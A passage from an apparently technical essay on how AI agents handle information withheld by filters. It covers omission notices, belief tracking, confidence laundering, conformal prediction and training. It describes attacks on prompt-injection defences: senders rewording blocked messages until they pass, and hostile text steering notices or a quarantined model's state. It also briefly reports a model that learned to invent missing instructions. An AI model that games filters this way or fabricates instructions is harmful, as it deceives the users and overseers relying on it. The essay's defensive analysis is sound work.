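Reminding participants on the decision screen to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut their error by about half. Practice on six earlier tasks, with the correct answers shown afterwards, made no difference. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports another experiment that also found strong neglect of selection, among people who learned about investments from others' results.

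So describing a filter accurately once, at the start, may not be enough. Enke's participants had understood the procedure and passed a test on it minutes earlier. Language models may behave differently from people, but reminders also helped three of the models in Zhang's time-travel puzzles, especially when a reminder appeared with every record.

### Omission notices

The simplest method is to put a notice where the missing item would have been. A useful notice would give the number of items, their type, the reason for removing them and a way to get them back. For the invoice, it might read: "One email about a payment was withheld because of suspected fraud. The account owner can open it."

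Some systems already use partial notices. FIDES gives its planner a variable name in place of hidden text, and one form of compaction leaves a line where it has cleared an old result. Neither gives a reason that would help an agent judge what the missing text contained. The best evidence for notices is indirect and comes from Enke's reminder and Zhang's notes. A direct test would compare the number of harmful actions by agents that receive no notice, a notice, or a notice with a reason.

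The main weakness is that software can mark only the omissions it has a record of. Nobody decided to hide the second data centre's log from the agent with the storage volume, so there was no record of an omission to mark. It would help if every tool's output included what the tool covers, for example "activity in data centre 1 only", which the programmer who wrote it usually knows. A model that summarises a long history has no record of which rules it dropped, so it is safer to keep the rules themselves, as the constraint extractor does.

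Notices also have to be reliable, because agents will learn to treat the absence of a notice as evidence that nothing was withheld. Suppose the filter fails to mark one in ten of the messages it withholds. When the agent sees neither an email nor a notice, the chance that a warning was sent is about 2%, but an agent that trusts the notices completely puts it at 0. At the costs above, the agent should pay in both cases. If a wrong payment cost 100 instead of 20, the agent should ask, but one that trusted the notices completely would still pay.

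### Keeping an explicit belief

Another approach is to have separate software calculate the probabilities and give the agent the result. Chattopadhayay and Halder did this for the Tiger problem, in which opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two sounds that agree, the chance of being right is about 97% and the average is +6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one sound.

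With GPT-4o, the agent that received the exact probabilities listened 1.45 times per game on average and opened the right door in 38 of 40 games. An agent that wrote its beliefs in ordinary words opened a door on the first turn every time and chose correctly in 32 games. An agent that saw only the latest observation had the same results, so the written belief had no effect.

This is weaker support than the paper's abstract suggests. When the researchers reran the same set-up, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games, close to the other agents' rate. The abstract also reports higher returns and more accurate probabilities on a simulated network attack, but the detailed results show no clear gain in return and slightly less accurate probabilities than the other two agents gave. The researchers also didn't run their planned comparison with an agent that reads the whole history, so their tests don't show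 that a computed belief is better than the full record.

In a smaller test that is more relevant to hidden information, the researchers stopped the software from using what the agent heard, so the probability stayed at 50%. In 23 of 25 games, the agent kept listening until time ran out. That is a poor score, but it is the safer way to fail because the agent opens no door when it has learned nothing and its stated probability reflects this.

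For the invoice, such software would need to know the filter's rates and how often warnings and routine mail normally arrive. The method's main weakness is that it needs a correct model. If someone makes the filter stricter without updating the model, the agent receives a precise but wrong probability.

### Passing doubt from one model to another

In systems with several models, one model can also withhold its uncertainty from the next by reporting only its conclusion. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to choose one of three search queries. It might favour the first with a probability of 95%, or with only 36% against 34% and 30% for the others. It sends the same query in both cases, so the next model can't tell a firm decision from a near tie. The paper calls this confidence laundering.

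Their remedy is to send a record of the doubt along with the decision. This could be a confidence score, a written explanation, or part of the first model's internal state (the numbers it computes while processing text). To compare these, they had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer each question 20 times using a web search tool. They counted a question as uncertain if its answers varied a lot in meaning. They then tested how well a second component could identify the uncertain questions from each type of record. The internal state worked best, ahead of the written explanation, the score and the answer alone. Across several models, passing on some signal of uncertainty also made the second component less overconfident.

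The comparison defines uncertainty as variation between answers, so it counts a wrong answer that never varies as certain. Van Buuren found the same problem with entropy. A record of this kind can therefore show where the first model's answers varied, but not where they were consistently wrong.

Passing on the quarantined model's internal state is also a bad choice for a design like CaMeL. That model has read the hostile text, so its internal state may carry the attacker's influence straight to the planner. It is safer to limit its answer to a short fixed list, such as "clear", "unclear" and "not stated", as FIDES can. The loss of detail seems worth it, especially as different companies' models usually can't read each other's internal states.

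### Deciding when to ask

Once an agent has a probability, it can decide whether to ask by using the threshold c/L or the more general rule from Liu and colleagues. With a notice, paying the invoice has an expected loss of 0.78 × 20, or about 15.7, and asking costs 1, so the agent should ask.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three types of step: getting new evidence, rearranging existing evidence to make it easier to use, and testing something to see how it responds. Telling an agent that an item was withheld and how to recover it adds a step of the first type, such as asking the user to open the withheld email. The agent might not otherwise know it could take that step.

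The paper reports no experiments, so its best result is its argument. The rule is hard to apply in practice, mainly because it needs accurate probabilities and costs. The paper also proposes a useful test that separates three abilities: recognising that the evidence is inadequate, choosing a step that would improve it, and using the result. In one version, the agent would be explicitly instructed to take the right step. In another, the step would be available, but the agent would have to realise that it needed it. An agent that passed only the first version could follow up a notice but could not detect a gap on its own.

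### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when an agent should ask for help, even if its model's probabilities are inaccurate. It measures how wrong those probabilities were in past cases and adjusts for that.

Suppose the right action is known in 99 past cases, and the target is to be right 90% of the time. The software scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, then finds the 90th smallest score, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.8, the software keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2 in a new case. If the model gives 0.70 to paying, 0.25 to holding and 0.05 to cancelling, two actions remain and the agent asks. If only one remains, the agent acts. As long as the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the right action is among those kept at least 90% of the time. This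 holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the software then keeps more actions and the agent asks more often.

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues applied this method to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo. If a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the model lists possible next steps, and the robot asks for help if more than one remains. In tests, KnowNo reached its target success rates with less human help than simpler methods. In 2024, Ren and others used the same idea to decide when a robot exploring a building had seen enough to answer a question. Another successor, introspective planning, reduces needless questions by having the model score the options only after it is given explanations of how people handled similar instructions.

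The guarantee is an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when information is missing. The filter withholds a warning for 9% of invoices. An agent that confidently paid all of those, and made no other mistakes, would be right 91% of the time and meet the 90% target. A stricter target helps but requires far more data. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 past cases. With fewer, it has to keep every action as an option and always ask.

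The guarantee also disappears if the new cases differ from the old ones, as when engineers calibrate an agent on complete mailboxes and then add a filter, or when attackers change their methods. At a minimum, developers should run the past cases through the same filter as the new ones. They could also calibrate separately for cases with and without an omission notice, so that good results on ordinary invoices don't hide bad results on the invoices that matter.

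### Training on incomplete cases

Developers can also train a model on pairs of cases that differ only in whether a decisive fact is present. The model should act when the fact is present and ask or stop when it is missing. Aggarwal's small model, trained on pairs of this general kind, learned not to answer unanswerable questions about share prices, but the training failed under some other conditions. The main weakness is that a model may learn surface features of the training cases instead of how to recognise that a fact is missing.

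The training cases also need the right responses. If developers remove a fact but keep the original answer as the target, they teach the model to make the fact up. Something like this happened to Claude Opus 4, which learned to invent instructions that were missing from its training transcripts.

It is unclear how much training this would take. Enke's participants didn't improve after six tasks with feedback, while the results of Jin and colleagues suggest that repeated feedback makes people more suspicious of silence. A developer can give a model thousands of examples, far more than either group received. But training can't replace notices, because if an empty mailbox looks exactly the same with and without a withheld message, a model can't learn to tell the two apart, though it could learn how often messages are withheld on average.

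### Secrets that a notice can reveal

A notice is useful because it reveals something about what the filter withheld, but this also means it can leak a secret. If an employee's agent receives the notice "One email withheld. Type: redundancies. Reason: managers only", it learns most of what the managers wanted to hide. Under strict information-flow rules, the notice should carry the same label as the email, because the software computed it from the email.

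Designers can preserve some secrecy by making notices vaguer or adding false ones, but the agent then asks more questions. Suppose the mail filter also sends a notice in a quarter of the cases where no further email exists. A notice then means a 42% chance of a warning instead of 78%, and the agent asks 215 questions per 1,000 payments instead of 115. If the filter sends a notice every time the agent sees no email, the agent learns nothing from a notice and is back to a 17% chance and 515 questions. For a payment warning, which isn't very secret, accurate notices are clearly better. For personnel or legal files, it may be better to tell the agent's supervisor about the omission and keep the agent away from decisions that depend on the withheld files.

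Notices could help attackers too. If an agent tells a sender that the filter blocked their message, the sender can keep rewording it until it gets through. Agents should therefore not pass notices on to outsiders.

### Attackers who trigger notices

Anyone who can send an email can try to make the filter withhold it. If an attacker sends one obviously suspicious message about every invoice, the agent always receives a notice. If the notices don't give the number of withheld messages, the chance of a real warning falls back to 17%, and the agent asks about every invoice for which it sees no other email. No money goes missing, but the company pays its suppliers late and someone has to answer the questions.

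An attacker who can use these notices to steer the agent is more dangerous than one who can only stall it. If a language model reads the blocked message and describes it in its own words, an attacker can influence the description. A notice such as "Withheld: supplier confirms new bank details" would be worse than no notice. Ordinary software should therefore choose the message type and the reason for withholding it from a fixed list, based on which rule the message broke. Even then, an attacker may be able to choose the category by writing a message that breaks the corresponding rule. For example, if an agent cancels an order whenever the filter withholds a fraud warning, a supplier's competitors could easily get its orders cancelled by sending warnings that the filter will block.

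For this reason, an agent should respond to a notice only with actions that are easy to reverse, such as asking or holding the payment for a day. It shouldn't open the message itself, since that would expose it to the attack the filter stopped. The user can open the message instead and, as in PRUDENTIA, decide whether to vouch for it.

### People who get too many questions

Most of these methods end with a question to a person. People who get many questions stop reading them carefully, so both the number of questions and the share that turn out to be important matter. An agent that knows only the filter's rates asks 515 questions per 1,000 payments, and about one in six concerns a real warning. With notices, it asks 115, and nearly four in five concern a real warning.

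Suppose the person answering reads half of the 515 questions and approves the rest without looking. About 45 of the 90 fraudulent or mistaken payments then go through. If notices cut the number of questions to 115 and the person reads 90% of them, about nine of those payments go through. These reading rates are illustrative, but an agent can do more harm by asking more often, even if each question is worth asking on its own. The cost c in the threshold should therefore include the attention a question takes away from later ones.

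A good notice also helps the agent ask questions that are easier to answer. A person asked only "Should I pay this invoice?" may quickly say yes. The agent can instead say, "The filter withheld an email about this payment as suspected fraud. Will you open it before I pay?" This gives the person a reason to look and something specific to check.
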